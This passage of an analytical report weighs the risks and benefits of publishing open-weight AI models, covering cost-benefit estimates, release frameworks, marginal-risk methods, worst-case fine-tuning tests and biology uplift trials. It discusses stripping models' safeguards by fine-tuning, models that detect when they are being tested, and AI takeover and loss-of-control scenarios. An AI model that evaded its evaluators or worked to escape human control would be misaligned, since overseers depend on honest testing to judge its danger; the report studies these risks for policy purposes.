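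The problem with requiring confident evidence of harm before blocking publication is that evidence about a rare disaster may arrive only with the disaster, when the weights are already public. But if the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough to block publication, no capable model could be published. One alternative is to estimate the harm, even if the estimate is uncertain, and compare it with the benefits.

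### An estimate that accepts the deaths

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) makes such an estimate for models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had recently said that it could not rule out this ability in Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist at Redwood Research, which does AI safety research outside the big AI companies, the kind of work that open weights help.

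Greenblatt guesses that publishing models at this level would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. That figure averages many years with no attack and a few terrible years. He starts from Covid, which he says killed about 30 million people, and thinks publication would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33%, or some of the pandemics would have to be much deadlier than Covid. Greenblatt does put a lot of weight on extreme outcomes, including a widely reported attack that inspires others.

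The estimate compares publication with a world in which nobody publishes such models and proprietary ones have high-quality safeguards. If those safeguards are poor, publication would add fewer deaths because some would happen anyway. Greenblatt calls the figure very uncertain but believes it is close to the estimates of relevant experts. A reader calculated that epidemics had killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year since 1900, or about 2.36 million people a year at today's population. Another 100,000 deaths would raise that total by about 4%. The reader could not say whether this was too high or too low.

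Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which gives a yearly cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For ordinary benefits to match that, publication would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model as a closed service. He doubts that it would, so he would call publication harmful if bioweapons and the economy were all that mattered.

He favors open release because he is more worried about AI systems taking over from humans. He puts the chance of this at roughly 30%, and estimates that AI will kill perhaps 20% of people in expectation. Open weights could reduce this danger by letting researchers outside the companies retrain models freely, study versions that don't refuse requests, and examine how the models work inside. Open weights could also make the public and politicians more aware of what AI can do, which might help against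 other dangers too, such as a small group using AI to stage a coup.

Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so publication would offset one year's 100,000 deaths if it reduced that expected toll by only about one part in 16,000. Someone who shares Greenblatt's fears can easily believe in a benefit that small. But nobody can measure such an effect, and an equally small increase in the expected toll would add to the 100,000 deaths instead of offsetting them. Greenblatt notes that open weights could help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably bad. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover far below 30% has much less reason to accept the deaths.

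Greenblatt writes that accepting the harm from open release would probably make no sense if governments and companies were going to handle the later risks reasonably well. The benefit would also shrink if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their proprietary models, because researchers could then do much of the same work without published weights.

He calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and does not campaign for publication, but he thinks people worried mainly about AI takeover should not campaign against it at this level of ability. He would consider it aggressive for a company to publish such a model on its own authority. He wants developers to test for the danger, remove virology data from training and press for better screening of DNA orders, which he thinks could eliminate most of the risk at this stage.

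Greenblatt expects publication to become harmful once a model can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy itself and adapt without human help. He is less certain about models that speed up the development of new biological weapons, but thinks publishing them would probably be bad too. He would also oppose a release that revealed important new methods to rival developers. If researchers largely solved the problem of controlling AI, he might favour publishing even very capable models, depending on the danger from bioweapons.

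danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that current open models are not intelligent enough, and cannot work for long enough, to begin improving themselves. The writer, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, adds that smaller laboratories lack the computing power for it. This is some reassurance, but a model could make research 1.5 times as fast while people still ran the laboratory. Greenblatt's limit is therefore lower than the one danielms discusses.

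In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander also declines to campaign against open weights, but for a different reason. He expects AI to make small attacks somewhat worse before it makes enormous ones possible, and thinks governments will react strongly to the first serious harm. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improving so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. Even with a warning, a ban would come too late for models already published.

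## The case for conditional release and the steps it asks of developers

A third group would let developers publish weights under conditions that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, expect that some weights may one day go only to verified users with approved purposes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that developers can often choose among several forms of access, not just between publishing a model and withholding it.

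Their framework, from November 2026, sets out steps for developers from before training until after publication. Five of its eight authors work for Concordia AI, the Beijing safety consultancy, and three for Z.ai. Z.ai publishes its models' weights and so benefits from rules that allow this. The authors cite the company's own release of GLM-5.3 as an example. The framework covers only open models whose dangerous abilities come close to those of the best proprietary ones. Concordia had already written a general framework with Shanghai AI Lab, but many of its measures work only if the developer can monitor users and cut off their access.

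Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Özcan and colleagues propose similar tiers in *Beyond the Binary*.

| Risk of open release | Concordia AI and Z.ai | *Beyond the Binary* |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, even if people modify the model | Green: publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems | Open access, as for most models |
| Tolerable with extra measures | Yellow: release in stages, admit vetted researchers, or offer an API while deciding | Downloads for verified researchers, or use in a closed test environment |
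| Unacceptable | Red: suspend release and evaluate again | Possibly no open tier at all |

The main difference is who decides which row a model belongs in. Tse and colleagues leave this to developers and accept that they will reach different conclusions about the same model. Özcan and colleagues see that as the problem. They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods, and they want developers to open a model only on credible evidence that they can control its risks. Their example is from 2025, when Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that did better on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but outsiders had no common test to settle the question.

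### Decisions before training

A developer has the most control before the model exists. It can keep hazardous material out of the training data and estimate the "safety gap", which is how much more dangerous the model would become if someone removed its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which this gap widened as models grew, so a developer planning a larger model should expect its refusals to hide a greater capacity for harm.

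Early estimates can miss abilities that emerge later. In the GLM-5.3 model card, Z.ai writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during the model's later training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding software flaws, but the model became better at exploiting them than Z.ai had planned. A developer that relied on its assessment of GLM-5.2 would have badly underestimated GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to repeat the relevant tests after any substantial change to the training, the architecture, the tools a model can use or the form of release.

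### Which attackers to plan for

A test result is hard to interpret without knowing which attacker the developer had in mind, because a model that is no use to a trained virologist may help a novice a great deal. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of attacker: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers who can modify a model on one machine, professional teams who can retrain it fully, and actors with money, data and computers comparable to the developer's. The provider of a proprietary model can try to deny some of these attackers access. Publishing the weights gives all of them access, and the more capable can then help the less capable. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the modified version, which an ordinary user then only has to download.

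*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes attackers in finer detail, rating them on six attributes. Evaluators would write down the ratings before testing, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial.

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Criminal group of five |
|---|---|---|
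| Skill with AI | Runs own models (level 2 of 5) | Builds systems around models (3 of 5) |
| Knowledge of the field | Some specific expertise (3 of 5) | Knows the concepts (2 of 5) |
| Organisation | Works alone (1 of 5) | Small group with an informal leader (2 of 5) |
| Equipment and facilities | Has access to a university laboratory (2 of 4) | Controls purpose-built infrastructure (3 of 4) |
| Money | Less than $1,000 (1 of 5) | $50,000 to $1 million (3 of 5) |
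| Time | One to six months (4 of 5) | One day to a week (2 of 5) |

The researcher already knows the science, so Zhang would test whether the model helps people with expertise to plan and organise. The criminals know less about their targets, so Zhang would measure how much the model speeds up their research over several sessions. A developer that described both only as moderately capable might run the wrong test for one of them.

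The ratings are harder to apply than they look. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits level 1 for skill with AI better than level 2. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but level 3 is for attackers who control their own. Two evaluators could easily score the same attacker differently, but written scores would at least show them where they disagree.

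Zhang's cost estimates also show why considering each attacker separately can be misleading. In a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than about $50,000 in today's money. Removing a model's refusals is cheap, but Zhang estimates that large-scale fine-tuning for dangerous tasks costs $1 million to $10 million. Few of those plotters could have paid for that, but they could have used the fine-tuned model if someone richer had made it and put it online.

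Tse and colleagues leave out the risk of people losing control of an AI system because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases it. They would add it if such evidence appeared. Amodei points out that a developer cannot withhold a model it has already published. This is arguably a reason to include the risk now, since the evidence might come only after an accident.

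### Testing the worst case

Ordinary safety tests evaluate a model in its original form. Anyone can modify a model with open weights, so the results show only the minimum danger it poses. Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own models before release by removing the safeguards, training the model further on dangerous tasks and measuring what it can then do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss.

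The result of a worst-case test is closer to what a capable attacker could achieve. But later attackers may have more money or better methods than the testers, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Mila institute, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A bad result is therefore a strong reason to withhold a model, while a good result is a much weaker reason to publish it.

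The tests also have to cover attackers with different levels of skill. A developer can put great effort into retraining a model and still learn little about what a novice could do with it, which depends on the novice's patience and ability to follow instructions. Zhang would use simple prompts to test what beginners could do and fine-tuning to test what experts could do.

### A lower threshold for open models

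Tse and colleagues judge the danger of a release on four dimensions. The *deployment environment* is where people will run the model and who oversees them. The *threat source* is whoever or whatever could cause harm, including attackers, faults in the model and careless operators. *Enabling capability* is what the model can do without extra safeguards, which for open weights means whatever a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand harm and recover from it, for instance through good cybersecurity and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb.

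Publishing a model's weights widens the range of environments it is used in and the range of possible attackers, so Tse and colleagues would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a proprietary one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model and that society will tolerate one success. If a proprietary model's provider blocks 95% of them, 50 get through, and one in 50 can be allowed to succeed. If no one blocks them, as with an open model, only one in 1,000 can be allowed to succeed, so the open model would have to be 20 times less useful to attackers. If the provider blocks only half, the open model would have to be half as useful to attackers as the proprietary one.

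The right threshold for open models therefore depends on how well proprietary safeguards work. Tse and colleagues set no numerical threshold and ask for an overall judgement across the four dimensions, which leaves a lot of discretion to a developer that wants to publish.

Resilience is also awkward to apply. Tse and colleagues write that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it, but published weights reach every country at once. The framework has no rule for choosing which country to judge by. A developer that chose one with excellent hospitals and computer security would ignore most of the places where people could use the model to do harm, while choosing the least prepared country might rule out almost any capable model.

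The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best proprietary ones:

- If it is more capable, the developer should do the most intensive tests, bring in outside auditors and keep monitoring after release.
- If it is about as capable, standard tests and shared safety guidance are enough.
- If it is well behind, simplified tests and self-regulation will do.

This spares developers of weaker models a lot of work, but it has the same weakness as withholding only the best models, because the rules loosen whenever the frontier advances. To catch models that remain dangerous, Tse and colleagues adopt red lines for particular harms from the earlier Concordia framework. Developers would still have to test thoroughly enough to notice that a model had crossed one.

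### Outside audits and release in stages

An outside auditor can catch what a developer has missed or prefers not to see. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues want auditors to have access to the weights and the model's internal states, because someone who can only send prompts cannot test how the model behaves after tampering. This requires the developer to trust an outsider with an unreleased product. It also matters who picks the auditor and whether the auditor may publish an unfavourable result.

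Releasing a model in stages lets the developer learn from real use while it can still change course. The developer might start with a few partners, then offer an API, and publish the weights last. Casper and colleagues say the benefit is that unexpected uses can be spotted before the model is openly available. But the early users are unlikely to be representative. Security firms that have signed an agreement will not behave like criminals, and an attacker who wants to avoid being watched may wait for the weights.

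Özcan and colleagues would not take some models to the last stage. They suggest giving downloads only to credentialed researchers, as the UK Biobank does with medical data, or letting researchers experiment in closed environments where they never handle the weights. The first option depends on every recipient keeping the file secure. The second is safer, but it rules out some research into how models work inside, and someone has to pay for the computers and staff. Neither gives a small business or an activist a model that nobody can take away, which is much of what supporters of open release want.

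### What the delay of GLM-5.3 could achieve

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company would first give access to a small group of launch partners, then widen it, and that it expected to publish the weights in about two weeks. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security firms, including Qi An Xin and Venustech, among those who helped test the model. Z.ai published the weights on the evening of 28 August, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home.

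During those two weeks, Z.ai could still correct a fault in every copy of the model or cancel the publication. Its partners could use the model to look for software flaws before attackers could run it in private, and other defenders had some warning. But much of the searching was already over. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay gave those projects' maintainers a little more time to write fixes, but two weeks is very short for that, and users then have to install them.

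Z.ai said that it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, and that it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. It can enforce these measures on its own service, but the delay does not let it enforce them on downloaded copies.

Announcing a date in advance also made it harder for Z.ai to act on bad test results. If the tests had found something serious on the thirteenth day, Z.ai would have had to postpone the release, disappoint its users and explain why. It might have done so, but a delay that ends when the developer meets a stated standard would reassure outsiders more than one that ends on a set date.

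Tse and colleagues cite this release as an example of choosing among several forms of access, but they do not place GLM-5.3 in a zone. They reserve full publication for the green zone, where the risk must be broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously fine-tunes the model. Z.ai was not bound by a framework that appeared three months later, but the release should meet that standard if it is to serve as a model for others. There is little public evidence that it does. The GLM-5.3 model card gives hacking scores and detailed test settings but no results from the two weeks of safety evaluation, and the technical report it cites is about the earlier GLM-5. Tse and colleagues' source for how the release went is Z.ai's statement of 14 August, which could only describe the company's plans.

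Z.ai also published a smaller relative of the model before the delay ended. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August that anyone could download GLM-5.3-Flash, which people had been trying under the name Ox Alpha. If Flash has much of the larger model's hacking ability, attackers did not have to wait the full two weeks to get it.

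Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that the delay showed Chinese practice "becoming more sophisticated". Concordia wrote a framework with Z.ai, and Wagner later commented on it. The delay was still a real step, because Z.ai gave up two weeks of downloads while competing with Moonshot's Kimi K3 for the lead among open models. It would set a better precedent if Z.ai published the test results.

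### Documentation and licence terms

Businesses that build on an open model need to know how the developer tested it and where its safeguards fail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, the document that describes a model to its users, and 75.2% of the models had some safety information.

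That figure is generous because the survey looked for safety-related words, and many cards warn that a model may produce harmful content without explaining how anyone tested it or what kind of attack defeated its safeguards. Among the 500, the more popular models were no better documented than the rest. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would also list the earlier models that shaped the new one, so that a business could tell whether the new model had inherited their faults.

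Only 21.2% of the models had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do. Such a policy usually has to be part of the licence to be enforceable. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the models had standard permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights for any purpose, and users don't have to agree to anything before using the model. The licence may override a list of forbidden uses that the developer publishes separately.

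Most of Alibaba's Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, while Alibaba's restrictions are in a usage policy that the model cards do not mention. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link. The licences themselves rely on copyright, which may not protect weights because no human wrote them.

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by writing their own licences, as Meta does for Llama. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes licences that forbid particular uses or limit how many users a business can serve for free. Developers still have to detect violations. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that people in China used Llama for military purposes, which its licence prohibited.

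The licence for GLM-5.3 allows fine-tuning and commercial use. IT Home reports that a company with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering the model as a service. Such companies are easy to identify and have reputations to protect, so they may well comply. The requirement exempts smaller hosting companies, some of which may be less careful, and anyone who runs the model privately.

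### Hosting platforms and modified copies

Tse and colleagues rely mainly on download sites and hosting companies to check users and watch for abuse after a model's weights are published. But platforms have not stopped the spread of models without safeguards, and Özcan and colleagues report hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone. The original restrictions on use also often disappear when people upload modified copies.

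Platforms scan for some dangers. Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI, whose Guardian tool looks for hidden backdoors and similar faults. These scans protect users against whoever made the model they download. Deciding whether a model would help someone build a weapon is a different and much harder task.

Developers can try to trace modified copies by hiding a signature in the weights or the output. Researchers can also work out which original model a copy came from. These methods may help investigators after an attack, although a determined person can defeat them. Public listings of modified copies are less informative because they include only what people choose to share. In early September, the GLM-5.3 page listed only three fine-tuned versions, although the model had been widely downloaded.

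If monitoring shows that a published model belongs in the red zone, the developer cannot move it back to a safer form of release. The developer can still warn hosts, businesses and defenders, and share what it knows about the danger. Tse and colleagues say that methods for monitoring open models are underdeveloped, which is another reason not to count on monitoring to make up for weak tests before release.

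### How common these steps are

In April 2026, Zhang found twelve developers with published policies on severe risks. Of the eight leading publishers of open weights in the table, only OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia were among the twelve.

| Developer | Policy on severe risks by April 2026 | What is known about its open releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with descriptions of attackers | Tested a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss before publishing it |
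| Meta | Yes, with descriptions of attackers | Published Llama 4 in 2025 without a public assessment against its own policy |
| Nvidia | Yes, without describing attackers | Uses its own permissive licence for some models |
| Z.ai | No | Used outside testers and a two-week delay for GLM-5.3, then co-wrote the November framework |
| Moonshot | No | US and UK government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
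| DeepSeek | No | Published R1's methods in a peer-reviewed paper, but presented no tests comparable to OpenAI's for a later 2025 model |
| Alibaba | No | Presented no comparable tests for a 2025 model, and Qwen's cards omit its usage policy |
| Mistral | No | Had guidance on filtering inputs in 2025, but no published tests of dangerous abilities |

Some of this evidence dates from 2025, and companies may run tests that they never publish. Özcan and colleagues reply that outsiders then have to take a company's word for it. Meta's release of Llama 4 shows that a written policy is no guarantee either.

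Once a model's weights are published, governments and independent researchers can test it without the developer's help. For example, the US and UK institutes' test of Kimi K3 helps people decide how worried to be about that model. But a test after publication cannot stop the release, so it is a poor substitute for an audit beforehand.

### Objections about enforcement and cost

Critics who want dangerous weights kept private can fairly object that most of these steps are voluntary. A developer that earns money or prestige from publication decides for itself whether its model is green, and nobody checks. Even if it follows the steps properly and holds a model back, a less careful rival may publish a similar one. Tse and colleagues also leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to cause harm.

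Common standards would help, but they are hard to agree on. Özcan and colleagues think formal international standards would take too long, and the national institutes that could set interim ones have different priorities. The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act's code of practice, which covers open models that pose systemic risks and calls for evaluations, adversarial tests and incident reports. The code also treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider if the changes significantly alter the model's abilities or risks.

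That last rule could be expensive for small developers. A company with a few engineers can start from GLM-5.3 and make it much better at one task without paying for a frontier training run. If it then had to do worst-case testing on the scale that Zhang estimates would cost $1 million to $10 million, it might decide not to publish. Large companies could afford the testing, so strict conditions might give them an even larger share of the market.

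Matching the amount of work to the level of danger partly answers this objection. Most small developers are well behind the frontier, and Tse and colleagues ask for only simplified tests at that level. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) calls for research into how little information a test can provide and still be useful, and whether a cheaper test would work equally well. Developers of the original models could also share their test methods and results, so that a company making a small change would only need to repeat the tests that its change affects.

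A small company that deliberately improves a frontier model's ability to hack or to plan biological experiments has a weaker claim to an exemption, because its size does not limit the harm others could do with the published weights. If it cannot afford to find out how dangerous the new model is, it could still offer the model through an API or to vetted users, though with less reach and independence.

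## How much an open-weight model adds to existing risks

A developer that wants to publish a model only if it adds little danger needs a way to estimate how much it adds. The usual method comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which defines marginal risk as the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible. Its 25 authors include researchers at Princeton and Stanford, but also employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models.

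In a blog post about the paper, Kapoor and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without such a comparison. In October 2023, MIT researchers examined what a malicious person could learn about pandemic pathogens from an open model, and recommended that developers stop publishing powerful weights. They had not checked how much of the same information people could find by searching the web.

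### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor and colleagues analyze one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps. One of their examples is using AI to find flaws in software.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst says who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. "Hacking" is too broad, because finding flaws and writing malicious programs need separate analyses.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers had automated tools for finding flaws long before language models, and they need only one flaw that works.
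3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies protect their systems in layers, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and many pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The comparison covers older tools and proprietary models. In early 2024 the authors knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws. They also doubted that a proprietary provider could reliably tell a criminal's search from a security engineer's.
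5. **Ask how easily defences could adapt.** Defenders can run the same models on their own code, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the assumptions.** The authors assumed that defenders would keep their advantage in tools, would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance.

They concluded that open models added little risk here. The fourth step is now outdated because Fasano and colleagues have shown that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own, and the assumptions in the sixth are in dispute. Readers can at least see which parts of the analysis need redoing, because its assumptions are written down.

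Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that only one covered all the steps. They judged the other six insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and proprietary models.

Written as a formula, the method is a subtraction:

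**marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it**

Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose email fraud costs 10,000 people in a hypothetical country $500 each every year. A new open-weight model writes more convincing scam emails, and email providers respond with better filters.

| Situation | Victims | Losses | Added by the release |
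|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 10,000 | $5 million | |
| Release, same filters | 14,000 | $7 million | $2 million |
| Release, new filters stop a tenth of the fraud | 12,600 | $6.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Release, new filters stop a quarter of the fraud | 10,500 | $5.25 million | $0.25 million |

If the two outcomes with new filters are equally likely and no others are possible, the marginal risk is $775,000 a year. But this figure counts the better filters as an effect of the release. If the providers were going to install the stronger ones anyway, losses without the release would have fallen to $3.75 million, and the release would add $1.5 million instead of $0.25 million, six times as much, even though the evidence about the model is the same.

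Much of the argument about marginal risk is about what would have happened without the release, which nobody can observe. Analysts have to judge what attackers could have got from proprietary models, what other developers would have published, and how defences would have developed.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that the method is not enough on its own to decide whether to publish a model. It does not weigh the harm against the benefits of release or the drawbacks of withholding the model, and it covers only the kinds of misuse that somebody has thought of. They also left out the possibility of AI systems escaping human control, which they considered speculative.

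### How small additions accumulate

A developer usually compares its model with what is available on the day of release. Suppose each new open model raises expected harm by 3% over the level after the previous release, and everyone considers an increase of less than 5% acceptable. The next ten releases would all pass, but together they would raise expected harm by about 34% (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, accepts marginal risk as one way to judge a release, but warns that small increases can compound into a substantial one even if each looked acceptable. It also describes marginal risk as hard to estimate, because the harm depends on what people do with a model after its release.

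One remedy is to measure every release from a fixed date. With the same 5% limit, the first model would pass and the second would fail, since two increases of 3% make 6.1%. However, a fixed date can hold a developer responsible for other companies' releases. If nine companies have already published, the tenth can prevent only the last 3% by withholding its model. That company can use the day-of-release comparison to make its own decision, but a government writing a rule for all ten needs the total increase.

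Risk does not have to compound from one release to the next, because defences may improve in between. But the risk from a model can also rise above the developer's estimate after release. Tse and colleagues point out that a comparison on the day of release does not establish how much harm will follow, because people may fine-tune the model in ways that weaken its safeguards further.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

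OpenAI made the best-documented attempt to measure marginal risk before a release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how the company attacked the larger gpt-oss model before publishing it in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

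The researchers first produced a version that refused almost nothing. They then trained the model further to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and, separately, at hacking. For comparison they used three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's proprietary o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

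In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was good at answering long written questions but was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. On four other tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most of the biology tests another open model did as well or nearly as well as the unmodified gpt-oss.

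The hacking results were much weaker. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and the extra training made little difference. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses: managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance it. This conclusion helped persuade OpenAI to publish the model's weights.

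The comparison with rival open models overstates the risk that gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not retrain those models and so underestimated what an attacker could already get from them. The comparison with o3 may understate it. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to represent an attacker who had got past its safeguards. If those safeguards stopped most attackers, gpt-oss gave them something new even where it scored below o3. The test scores don't measure how often the safeguards would have stopped them.

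Small differences are also hard to detect. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several percentage points wide on some tests. A developer could therefore find no measurable increase at each of ten releases while the total risk kept rising. Wallace and colleagues recommend assessing the absolute level of danger as well as the increase from each release, so that small increases do not add up to a dangerous level unnoticed.

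Zhang finds the same results less reassuring because the best models, both open and closed, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on one biology test. A model can add very little to what other models can do when all of them perform close to expert level. Bengio and colleagues also report OpenAI's finding, but caution that researchers still struggle to measure how well safeguards would withstand real attacks.

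The study's findings are now out of date. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, and GLM-5.3 is far better at hacking than any model Wallace and colleagues tested. Their results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether it is safe to publish a frontier model in late 2026. Their procedure is still useful if developers repeat it with current models on both sides of the comparison.

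### What uplift trials show about biology

Tests like OpenAI's measure what a model can do alone. An uplift trial measures how much better people do with a model than without it, which is a more direct measure of the risk. The early trials found little uplift. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave 15 teams internet access and some of them a language model as well, and found no significant difference in the quality of their attack plans. OpenAI's 2024 trial also found no significant advantage. Supporters of open models often cited these results, but RAND's trial used models from the summer of 2023, and with only 15 teams it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

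Later trials show large gains on written tests and much smaller ones in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, reports that models made novices roughly four times as accurate, based on 57 participants and with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 6.9 times. Novices with models beat human experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so more practised users might have gained more.

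Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants the procedures. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

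Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though even this difference could have been due to chance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

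People with models did get further. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. By the end, people with models were less impressed by them than at the start, while people without models had become more convinced that one would have helped.

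The two trials are compatible, because a written test checks only for correct answers, while laboratory work also requires steady hands, the right materials and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. The laboratory result is better evidence of what a novice could make, but it is imprecise because so few people in either group finished. How much a 1.4-fold increase would matter depends on how many people are trying to make such a weapon.

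*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger planning trial, run by Amazon, which sells proprietary models. Amazon recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties, and 67 experts to grade the plans. Some participants had a model from the start. Others started with a search engine, and some of them later revised their plans with a model. The experts did not know who had used a model.

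In all four areas, the experts sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as a specialist teacher's. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological attacks. The model may still have improved plans in biology, but the results show that expert-sounding answers don't automatically lead to better plans.

These three trials mainly measure how much AI helps people beyond what the internet already offers. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how much the model adds to the AI that people can already use. Reflection, an American AI company, tried to measure this for its model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used the open-weight Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus.

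Reflection concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gave novices material help, but the study's design provides little support for that conclusion. Each group had only ten people, so one unusual plan could shift the average considerably, and Reflection reports a significant outlier. The study also had no group working without a model, so it can show whether one model helps more than the other but not how much either helps. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

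### SaferAI's assessment of GLM-5.2

In 2026, the safety non-profit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with leading proprietary models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by a few months. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish that test. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

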